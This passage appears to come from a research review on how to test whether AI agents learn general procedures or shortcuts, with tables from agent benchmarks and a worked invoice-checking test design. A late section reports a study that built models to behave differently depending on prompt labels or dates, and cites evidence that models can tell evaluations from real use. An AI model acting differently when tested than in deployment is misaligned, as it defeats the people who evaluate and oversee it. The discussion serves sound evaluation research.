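| Query: irrelevant details added | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Action: tool has a synonymous name | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Action: tool has a random name | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Action: familiar name now has another function | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Action: order of steps reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
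| Observation: plain text replaces structured data | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Observation: error names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Domain: places become medical facilities | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The version trained by reinforcement learning handled new tool names and error messages better than the supervised version. When an error message named a replacement tool, the first version usually switched to it, while the supervised version often continued as if the old tool had worked. Lv and colleagues suggest that the supervised version was trained only on recordings in which every call succeeded, so its training didn't teach it to respond to errors.

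Irrelevant details in the request lowered accuracy by 30 points after reinforcement learning, compared with 7 after supervised training. Both versions lost more than half their accuracy when they had to do the steps in the opposite order.

With random names, the model trained with supervision lost 17 points of accuracy, compared with 7 for the untrained model. As a share of their original accuracy, however, those losses are 21% and 24%, so the supervised model was proportionally about as sensitive to the change as it was before training. The model trained by reinforcement lost only 6% of its original accuracy.

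The medical test gives clearer evidence against supervised training. The model trained that way lost 28% of its accuracy, compared with 9% for the untrained model and 4% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Each medical tool corresponds to one of the original tools, and the sequence of steps stays the same. The test is therefore closer to renaming everything at once than to giving the agent an unfamiliar kind of work, though Lv and colleagues describe it as a change of domain.

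Some changes in the table go beyond names and formats. Reversing the order of the tools requires a new plan, and changing a tool's function may require a different choice. An agent that learned the original procedure correctly can still fail these tests. The experiment also covers only one small model in an artificial setting, so the advantage of reinforcement may not hold for larger agents or other tools.

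Lv and colleagues also added renamed tools, unexpected messages and unrecoverable errors to the supervised training data. On one test in which a familiar tool had changed its function, the agent then lost 4% of its original accuracy instead of 50%. When a necessary tool failed and no alternative existed, it correctly refused 99.6% of tasks, up from 0.2%. The second result is less surprising, because the added data included the same kind of failure and showed the model how to refuse.

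### When the information itself changes

In a different kind of test, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedure, the context from earlier work, or the description of the tools. Each change removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or inserted an error, giving 12 kinds of change in total.

Researchers tested ten models on 25 professional tasks from APEX-Agents and 25 software tasks from Toolathlon, running each task once for each kind of interface change. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 on APEX-Agents and from 34.0 to 29.7 on Toolathlon, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 81.0 to 68.2 and from 32.0 to 28.3. With so few tasks, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

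A high score on the original interface didn't guarantee a small drop when the interface changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best original score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, but fell to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3.

Many of the changes require an extra step, so these drops don't show that the models had memorised an interface. In one task about a company acquisition, Xu and colleagues removed a number that the calculation needed. The final answer stayed the same, but the agent now had to notice that the number was missing and ask the user for it. Script P has the same problem with a dollar invoice if the exchange rate is missing.

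The earlier test changed the invoice limit in the agent's notes from 2% to 5% to see whether the agent used them. If the grader still expects 2%, the notes are false and following them counts as a mistake. The agent then has to find the correct limit elsewhere and recognise that it conflicts with the notes.

PIPE and *AgentPerturb* can test different things when they rename a tool. PIPE translates each new name, so the instructions remain accurate. *AgentPerturb* can change the name given to the agent without changing the underlying software, so calls using that name fail and the agent has to discover the right name.

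False tool descriptions can do more damage because they don't cause an error. In 19 tests with the model Hunyuan-3-High, a misleading tool description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points. Listing a nonexistent tool lowered it by 4.3 points in 23 tests, and hiding a real one lowered it by 5.3 points in 19. One misleading description claimed that a tool could read only certain kinds of file. An agent that relied on this description would never try other kinds, so it would never discover that the description was wrong.

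Xu and colleagues also examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task but failed after a change. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. The most common first mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. An agent can make this mistake even when it is following the right procedure.

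## Transfer to longer tasks and unfamiliar environments

Testing whether a procedure still works in unfamiliar settings (level 5) requires changing the task itself, not just renaming its actions. The new task may need more steps, combine steps in new ways, or take place in an environment with different rules and actions. An agent can fail these tests because it relies on a shortcut, but it can also fail for other reasons, the simplest being that small errors add up.

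### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right with 99% probability completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
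|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

An agent that knows the right rule for invoices but slips on 1% of them will make at least one mistake in 63% of batches of 100. An agent whose shortcut is certain to fail on such a batch will make a mistake in every one. One failed batch therefore multiplies the odds that an agent has learned the rule rather than the shortcut by 0.63 ÷ 1 = 0.63, which is weak evidence against the rule. A perfect batch would rule out the shortcut.

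The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices its mistakes. If the agent corrects nine out of ten slips, its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But the formula overestimates success if later steps are harder, for instance because the agent loses track of earlier results as the record grows. A tester can check whether length itself lowers success by measuring the success rate on short pieces of a task, calculating from it how often the whole task should succeed, and comparing that with the actual rate.

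### New maps and longer paths

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with small language models trained from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps. The models first learned from random walks over all the maps, which showed which points were neighbours. They then learned shortest paths on one map only. Each question gave a start and an end, and the model had to write the whole route as compass directions, without intermediate reasoning. An answer was correct only if no shorter route existed.

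The models found more than 90% of the shortest paths on new maps, provided the paths were no longer than those in training. The new maps shared no points with the one map used for shortest-path training, but the models had already encountered these maps in the random walks.

Success fell sharply on longer paths. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two halves of familiar length and tested the halves separately.

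| Result | Paths of 21–30 moves | Paths of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct, if both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The models completed the longest paths only 53% of the time, compared with the roughly 80% expected if mistakes on the halves were the only problem. Even when a model could solve both halves, it completed the whole path less than 60% of the time, so error accumulation explains only part of the drop. Tong and colleagues call the rest "recursive instability", which describes the problem without explaining it. The models had already seen long sequences, since the random walks were much longer than the paths in the second stage of training.

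Success on new maps doesn't imply success on longer paths. A new map changes which moves are possible, but a rule such as "move to a neighbour closer to the end" still works, and the model has to apply it no more often than in training. On a longer path, the model has to apply the same rule more times without losing track of its position. A model might also succeed on longer paths but fail on new maps, if it had memorised one map in pieces and could join them into longer routes.

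Adding a few examples of 32 or 34 moves, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-move paths to nearly 90%. Shorter examples of 22 or 24 moves helped little, even when they made up 12% of the data, and examples of 80 moves made the results worse. The models could evidently learn to handle 30 moves, but training on shorter paths hadn't taught them to. Claims about such a model should therefore state the range of path lengths as well as the kind of map.

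Other changes helped less. Letting a model produce ten routes and keeping the shortest raised its scores, but the scores still fell as the paths grew longer. Reinforcement learning made prolonged training more stable but never beat the best supervised model on new maps or longer paths.

With a small training budget, the models also did better on new maps when they had practised on more questions. They found 94% of the paths when every example was a different question, and 82% when they saw fewer questions with 32 solutions each.

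These models were much more limited than current agents. They had no tools and couldn't see where they were after each move, whereas an agent with a code interpreter could write a standard shortest-path program and run it on a map of any size. Even without tools, a model may do better if it can work through the problem in writing. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that, in a similar experiment on layered graphs, training models to write out intermediate steps substantially improved their performance. Models trained on long solutions with backtracking also did better on unseen graphs than models trained on efficient solutions. This result is about new graphs rather than longer paths, but it suggests that a model's failure to give a long answer all at once may be weak evidence of what it could do if it wrote out the steps.

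### From easy tasks to hard ones

For agents that act in several steps, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested both harder tasks and new environments. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning in five environments:

- WebShop, the simulated shop.
- SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine.
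- TextCraft, a text game about crafting items as in Minecraft.
- ALFWorld, the household tasks.
- BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent moves around and handles objects.

The researchers first split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. The table shows the 7B model's average scores, out of 100, on the hard test tasks.

| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
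|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks added 39.7 points on average, compared with 45.0 for training on hard tasks. So within a familiar environment, most of the benefit carried over to tasks the model had found difficult.

A hard task isn't necessarily a long one, though, and some of the improvement may come from learning how the environment works. A model that hasn't learned which commands ALFWorld accepts will fail on both easy and hard tasks, and training on either can fix that. The gain was smallest on SearchQA, perhaps because learning the commands is only a small part of learning to find an obscure fact.

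### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi and colleagues then trained a model in one environment and tested it in all five. The actions, observations and goals all changed between environments, whereas each new tool in OpenAgent's medical test had matched an old one. Each row of the table shows the 7B model's scores after training in one environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
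|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the 7B model's score by an average of 41.5 points in the environment it trained on, but by only 3.4 points in other environments. The 3B model's average gain in other environments was similar, at 3.3 points. The 7B model improved in 15 of the 20 pairings of different training and test environments, but much of its average gain came from BabyAI, where training elsewhere added 10.6 points. Training elsewhere made almost no difference on SearchQA on average and slightly lowered the score on ALFWorld.

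The largest gain, from 28.6 to 47.1, was on WebShop after training on SearchQA. Both environments require the agent to search, and skill at choosing search terms may have carried over. In one run that Xi and colleagues describe, the untrained agent typed the customer's entire request into the shop's search bar and got irrelevant products. After SearchQA training, the agent searched for the key details and found the right item.

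The largest loss was also on WebShop, where BabyAI training lowered the 7B model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and the researchers argue that the agent came to depend on it. But they didn't train a version without the list, and BabyAI differs from WebShop in many other ways, including its simple tasks. The explanation is also doubtful because the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, although its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5.

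Training in several environments in turn added new skills without erasing old ones. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the 7B model scored 86.3 on WebShop and 82.5 on TextCraft, about the same as when it trained on each one alone. But this kind of training may not help in environments that are left out. When BabyAI training followed TextCraft training, the model's score on WebShop, which was not part of that training, fell from 38.3 to 23.0.

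### When training makes other skills worse

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses instead of small gains. They trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, the simulated science experiments of SciWorld, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The untrained model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, so they prepared it before the reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates, in percent, for a version prepared with examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld.

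| Trained by reinforcement in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Success rose by 36.3 percentage points on average in the training environment and fell in all 12 other combinations, by 4.4 points on average. (The paper's figures aren't entirely consistent. After ALFWorld training, it gives WebShop success as 30.5% in one place and 17.8% in another, and the lower figure would make the average loss larger.)

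Llama's results may differ from Xi and colleagues' partly because it had already been trained on three of the four environments before reinforcement learning began, so tests in those environments partly measured forgetting. The Qwen models had no such earlier training. Llama's success also fell on Sokoban, the only environment its earlier training left out. In another version, trained beforehand only on WebShop, Sokoban success stayed about the same after further training on WebShop or ALFWorld. The earlier training seems to have protected the skills it covered and made others easier to lose.

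Liu and colleagues looked for features of a training environment that limit the harm to an agent's other skills. Training in SciWorld and Sokoban did the least harm, and both require long sequences of actions and give a lot of information about each situation. Realism didn't seem to matter, because Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved other skills better than the household simulation did. However, with only four environments, many other features could fit the same ranking, and the researchers call this evidence indicative.

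The researchers therefore tested one of these features by adding irrelevant details, such as "the wall is painted blue", to the agent's observations in about half of the training runs, while leaving the task unchanged. After WebShop training, the model's average success in the other three environments was 17.7% with the extra details and 13.3% without them. The gains after ALFWorld and Sokoban training were little more than one percentage point.

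The paper reports larger effects for the version that had practised only on WebShop, with relative improvements of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, but the improvements calculated from its success rates are only about 20%, 22% and 30%. Even with the extra details, average success in the other environments was lower than before reinforcement learning in all six experiments. The details reduced this drop, so they may stop an agent from relying on incidental features of its training environment, but they didn't give it a skill that improved its performance elsewhere.

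Both studies compare the training environment with others that differ from it in many ways, so they can't show how quickly a benefit fades as tasks become less similar. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) measures this in competitive programming, using 256 test problems at five controlled distances from the training examples (D0 to D4). Gains shrank with distance for in-context learning, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though the pattern differed between methods. Averaging across distances can hide these differences, because a method that helps only on close variants may score as well as one that helps a little everywhere.

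### Search agents from a fictional world

Stronger evidence of transfer comes from agents that learned to search in a world of invented people. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and used templates to write an article about each one. The agents had to search these articles to answer questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?", which had up to seven links. A program worked out every answer from the rules of the world, so neither people nor language models had to write or grade anything.

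The researchers trained four small models on about 55,000 questions and tested them on six outside benchmarks, most of them based on real Wikipedia articles. All four improved on all six. To find out how much the fictional world contributed, they also trained each model on the same number of real questions. The table shows results for one training run with Qwen2.5-7B. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, and 100 is a perfect match.

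| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | SynthWorlds-RM | SynthWorlds-SM | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 29.1 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| Fictional world | 62.2 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| Real questions | 74.1 | 71.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 33.8 | 30.7 |

The agent can't have learned the answers to real questions from articles about invented people. It must have learned something about searching, which makes this transfer impressive. But the tests still had a lot in common with the training. The agent used the same search commands, received the same instructions, and again had to connect facts from several articles. Both training and testing also scored the words of a short final answer.

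Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to use the search tool and give answers in the expected form. This is especially likely for the weakest models. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 3.8 to 27.0 on SynthWorlds-SM, and its low starting score may have been due to trouble with the basic procedure of searching and answering. The results support transfer to new facts, documents and styles of writing, but not to a different kind of task.

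The two SynthWorlds benchmarks help distinguish searching from remembering. Their questions have the same structure, but RM uses real people and places while SM uses invented ones. An agent that relies partly on remembered facts should do better on RM. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 8 points higher on RM than on SM. The gap grew to 11 points after training on real-world questions and fell to zero after training in a fictional world. Training on real-world questions apparently rewarded the model for using what it already knew, which works only when the questions are about familiar facts.

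However, avoiding this shortcut didn't always produce the best score. Training on real questions gave the 7B model higher scores on four of the six benchmarks, including SynthWorlds-RM. Remembered facts help an agent answer questions about the real world, and they count as a shortcut only if the claim is that the agent can find the answer by searching.

Kabra and colleagues also tested the agents on new fictional worlds. The agents performed about the same in another world of 1,000 people and only slightly worse in one of 10,000, so they hadn't merely memorised the first world. The Qwen models also searched more when a question had more links, as we would expect if they were following the links one by one. Phi-4-mini's scores improved too, but it didn't show this pattern, so higher scores alone don't establish that the models learned the same procedure.

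### A shortcut that training rewarded

In a more complicated version of the fictional world, Kabra and colleagues added personal details to the questions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" The agent was meant to use these details while following the links between people, but it learned the shortcut of pasting the whole question into the search engine.

This worked in training because some details were rare. The search engine returns articles that resemble the query, so a specific date of birth or an unusual occupation could bring up the right article immediately, and the agent could answer without working out who Alice's parent was. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training strengthened this habit just as it would have strengthened a proper search.

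Real questions seldom contain such revealing details, but the agent kept using the same method. In most runs on the outside benchmarks, it first searched for the exact question. If that failed, it usually tried a slightly different wording.

One test question was, "What song did Paul McCartney write for the performer of Valotte?" The agent trained with the extra details made six nearly identical searches and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", a song by Julian Lennon. An agent trained without them split the question into parts. It found that Lennon performed "Valotte", searched for the song McCartney had written for him, and correctly answered "Hey Jude".

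Adding the details made the training questions look more demanding, but agents trained on them transferred worse to real benchmarks. Questions that asked the agent to compare two people, such as which was older, helped with real comparison questions but didn't improve the overall results. Agents trained on the simplest version, which had only links between people, transferred at least as well as agents trained on the other two.

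This is unusually good evidence of a shortcut because the logs show the agent's method, the training environment explains why it worked, and the outside tests show where it fails. The comparison is small, with only two 3B models and two training runs for each. One of the Llama runs with the extra details became unstable, so the researchers used an earlier copy of the model. They also didn't test their explanation by removing the rare details or blocking searches that repeat the question. But the direct link between the agent's searches and its wrong answers makes their account convincing.

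The pasted question also appeared in the WebShop example, where training on SearchQA had removed the habit. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach or remove the same shortcut, depending on what the training tasks reward. The score in the training environment rose in both cases, so it couldn't be used to tell whether the agent had learned the shortcut or lost it.

### Credit for the model and credit for the harness

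A real improvement on unfamiliar tasks may come partly from the test setup. For their main tests, Kabra and colleagues gave the agents a better search engine than in training, twice as many turns and four times as much room for text. They also tested the same models with the training setup. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on FRAMES, a set of 824 difficult questions that can require facts from up to 15 articles.

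| Training | Weaker setup | Stronger setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Fictional world | 26.9 | 34.9 |
| Real questions | 19.4 | 30.7 |

Each row uses the same model weights, so differences within a row come from the setup. The stronger setup added 0.9 points for the untrained model, 8.0 after training in the fictional world, and 11.3 after training on real questions. Perhaps the untrained model didn't search well enough to benefit from a better search engine or more turns.

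Together, training in the fictional world and the stronger setup raised the score from 15.3 to 34.9, a gain of 19.6 points. Training alone added 11.6 points and the setup alone added 0.9. The other 7.1 points appeared only when the two were combined.

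## A test design that would support the claim

Each test described so far leaves another explanation open. A stored note can raise an agent's score and still be a shortcut, and an agent can succeed on a supposedly unfamiliar website because the model already knew it from training. Combining the tests gives stronger evidence if the tester can say what each one adds.

### The argument in five premises

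1. The claim states the range of cases it covers. Otherwise, its author could dismiss any failure as outside the claim.
2. The test cases represent that range. Twenty invoices in euros can't represent invoices in general.
3. Every plausible shortcut would fail the test. If one would pass, a perfect score doesn't count against it.
4. The agent passes while its memory, skills and weights can't change. If it learns from the test, the test cases become practice cases.
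5. The agent would have done clearly worse without what it learned. If not, it may have the procedure, but nothing shows that it got it from practice.

If all five hold, the tester has good evidence that the agent has learned a procedure for the stated range. The argument doesn't support any claim about cases outside that range.

One set of cases can rarely support both premise 2 and premise 3. A random sample of real work can miss the rare cases that expose a shortcut, while cases chosen to expose shortcuts are too unusual to show how often the agent would make mistakes in practice. The tester therefore needs a random sample to estimate the error rate and a second, hand-built set to rule out shortcuts.

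### The design applied to invoices

Suppose the accounts department claims that its agent can check any supplier's invoice in euros, dollars or pounds against one order in euros, given the exchange rate. The claim covers any layout that shows the total, but not credit notes or partial invoices. The department has the agent practise on the 20 fixtures, all in euros, and then freezes the agent.

For the random sample, the department takes 300 invoices that arrive after the freeze. Most will be in euros and from familiar suppliers. For the second set, the tester finds 50 suppliers that don't appear in the fixtures, each with its own layout, and prepares four invoices from each. The table shows the four invoices for an order of 1,000 euros, at 1.10 dollars or 0.85 pounds to the euro. The tester scales the amounts for larger and smaller orders.

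| Rule the agent might follow | €1,010 | €1,030 | $1,100 | £900 | Score out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script P, the correct rule | Approve | Reject | Approve | Reject | 200 |
| Script S, which approves only supplier A | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | 100 |
| Reject only the suppliers with bad fixtures | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | 100 |
| Script C, which never converts currency | Approve | Reject | Reject | Approve | 100 |
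| Approve only if the two numbers are identical | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | 100 |
| Convert currency but allow 5% above the order | Approve | Approve | Approve | Reject | 150 |

The agent might also take the shortcut of treating the first amount on the page as the total. To check for this, the tester can print the customer's previous balance above the total in half of the layouts, and choose a balance that would reverse the decision if the agent mistook it for the total.

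The department must also decide in advance what counts as a pass. It might require at least 190 correct decisions out of 200, with at least 45 out of 50 in each column. An agent that follows the right rule but gets 2% of invoices wrong would average 196, while none of the shortcuts in the table scores above 150. The column minimum stops an agent from passing if it makes all ten permitted mistakes on pounds. If the department set the threshold after seeing the results, it might be tempted to accept 170 or to exclude pounds from the claim.

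To test premise 5, the department gives the same 200 invoices to the same model three times with an equal budget, first with no skill, then with irrelevant text, and then with a skill that it wrote before seeing any fixtures. It might require the trained agent to get at least 40 more invoices right than the best of these three runs. It can also rename the fields and actions to see whether the agent depends on familiar words.

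| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Every decision is in the right format | Level 1 |
| The agent passes the 20 fixtures | Level 2 |
| The frozen agent passes the 300 random invoices | Level 3 |
| It also passes euro invoices from new suppliers in new layouts | Level 4, for euros |
| It also passes the dollar and pound invoices | Level 5, for those currencies |
| It passes everything, but so does the model without the skill | The agent can do the task, but may not have learned it from practice |
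| It fails, then passes the same invoices after a revision | Level 2, until it passes a fresh test |

If the agent fails on euro invoices from new suppliers, either the supplier or the layout could be the cause, because both are new. The test would separate the two if it included some familiar suppliers' invoices in new layouts and some new suppliers' invoices in familiar layouts.

### Why task families matter more than task counts

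The 200 invoices provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would. If the agent can't read a supplier's layout, it will probably get several of that supplier's invoices wrong for the same reason. Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. For families of equal size,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. A ρ of 0 means that results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and a ρ of 1 means that all the tasks in a family succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information.

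Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks in 5 families of 40, with a correlation of 0.3 between results on tasks in the same family. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the test provides only about as much information as 16 independent tasks would. Spreading the same 200 tasks over more families greatly increases that number.

| Families | Tasks in each | Design effect if ρ = 0.3 | Equivalent independent tasks |
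|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 12.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |

With five families, adding tasks hardly helps. However many tasks each family has, together they can't provide more information than about 17 independent tasks (5 ÷ 0.3).

If an agent succeeds on 80% of 200 independent tasks, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If the tasks instead come from five families of 40, correlation between results within each family can raise the margin to about 20 points, so a reported gain of 10 points could easily be chance. Researchers rarely know this correlation before a test, but they can estimate it if they record the results for each family. Readers can't judge a paper's margin of error if it gives only the total number of tasks.

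### Trying a shallow program first

Before relying on a test, the tester should run a shallow program on it that clearly lacks the procedure. If that program passes, an agent with a shortcut could pass too. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used a lookup table of each tool's usual label to predict which agent actions a benchmark had marked unsafe. The table's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) was 0.901 when the training and test data came from the same mix of domains, but 0.495 when the test data came from a domain left out of training.

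Such a check could reveal a flaw in the 200 invoices. Every dollar invoice should be approved and every pound invoice should be rejected, so a program could score 200 out of 200 without converting any currency. It would only need to apply the 2% rule to euro invoices, approve all the dollar invoices and reject all the pound invoices.

To fix this, the tester can change the foreign invoices for half of the suppliers to $1,150, which is above the limit, and £800, which is below it. The shallow program then scores 150. Script C's score rises from 100 to 150, because comparing the bare numbers happens to give the right answer for the new invoices, but it is still far below 190. The tester should also vary the exchange rates, or a script with hard-coded rates could pass.

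If a shallow program fails the test, that rules out only the shortcut the program uses. It helps if someone other than the test's designer writes several such programs, because the designer may not notice the test's accidental patterns.

### No finite test can prove generality

The five premises rule out only the shortcuts that someone thought plausible, so an agent using a shortcut that nobody considered could still pass. But if the rule is small and explicit, a tester can check a very large number of cases. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) describes a test of a program that decides whether a situation meets the seven conditions of a policy. The test used one to three acceptable values for each condition and two to six unacceptable ones, such as missing fields, wrong data types and a timestamp from the future. Combining these values gave 378,000 situations, which covered every possible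 set of broken conditions. The program accepted exactly the 54 situations that met all seven conditions and correctly identified the broken conditions in all the others.

Even this test covers only the chosen values. The paper also reports checks on eight deliberately faulty versions of the program, including one that accepted future timestamps and one that ignored a condition for refusing. Each faulty version failed at least one check. As in mutation testing, these failures show that the checks can detect faults, which is more informative than the large number of situations tested.

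### An agent may fail a procedure it knows

An agent can fail a test even when it has learned the procedure. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. For example, native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" even though they know the right form.

Firestone proposes removing whatever may be keeping a subject from showing what it knows, then testing again. For example, babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them objects that rested on a surface or floated in the air, babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

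Removing the obstacle can also confirm that the knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language, but he still didn't master its grammar.

Firestone's main examples for machines come from image classification. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* applies the distinction to AI evaluation more broadly, and cites work by Hu and Frank which found that extra task demands can hide a model's capabilities.

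Suppose the invoice agent makes mistakes when it receives 100 invoices at once. The tester can give it the same invoices one at a time, or give it a calculator. If the mistakes disappear, the agent probably knows the rule but loses track of the numbers or calculates badly. If it still rejects every invoice from a new supplier, neither problem explains the failure.

Without such a second test, people could excuse any failure as only a performance problem. That explanation also matters less to a department that has to process 100 invoices at once. Even if the agent knows the rule, it would be wrong to claim that it can handle that workload.

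### Behaviour that changes outside the test

An agent might follow one procedure under test conditions and another elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small models to have this fault. They labelled multiple-choice questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on a mixture of two behaviours. One, called Alice, answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. The other, called Bob, does the reverse. The fine-tuned model behaved like Alice about half the time and like Bob the other half.

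The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but on questions labelled B it fell from 0.40 to zero. The questions were identical except for the label. A held-out test that used only the label A would have shown the improvement but not the drop.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture:

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + …

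Here x is the prompt and y is the response. Each numbered π is one behaviour, and its weight w is how likely the model is to follow it. In their simplified version, training changes only the weights. The weights of behaviours that earn less than the highest reward shrink toward zero. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight increases its lead.

Scripts P and S both get every answer right on the 20 fixtures. By this account, training on the fixtures would therefore strengthen whichever of the two rules the model was already more likely to use, whether or not it was the correct one.

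In another experiment, the labels were years, and the researchers trained a model first on questions labelled 2025 and then on those labelled 2026. Accuracy improved for each year in turn but stayed at zero for 2027. The researchers built these failures into the models and present them as proof that such failures can occur, so the results don't show how often they arise naturally.

The stated range should include the conditions of use, and the test should vary them. A tester can easily put next year's date on half of the invoices, but making a test look like ordinary work is harder. Barzdukas and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can distinguish evaluations from real use, so a test before deployment may not be enough. The department should also have people check a random sample of the agent's real decisions.

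### Procedures made of heuristics

Another objection is that every procedure may be a set of heuristics, simple rules that each work in some cases. Procedures and shortcuts would then differ only in degree.

Research on how models do arithmetic gives this some support. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. To find which parts of the network mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different sum and measured the effect on the answer. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to get most sums right, and 91% of these neurons matched a simple numerical pattern.

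For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each makes the right answer, 158, slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely output. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, while accuracy on other problems generally fell less.

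One limit of the study is that the researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves. Another is that Llama 3 8B processes each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, and a model that processes the digits separately may work differently.

A procedure doesn't have to be a single algorithm. Llama's heuristics respond to the numbers in the sum, which determine the answer, whereas script S responds to a supplier's name. A set of heuristics is a procedure for a stated range if it gives the right answer throughout that range by responding to what determines the answer. Llama's heuristics don't quite meet this standard because the model still gets some sums wrong. The objection is therefore right that the difference can be one of degree, but a tester can measure that degree as an error rate over a stated range.

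It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone why a model fails. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that accurately predicted planets' orbits. When researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers fitted a nonsensical law of gravity. The paper concludes that such models behave as if they had learned task-specific heuristics that fail to generalize. But according to a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the reason for the failure is still unclear.

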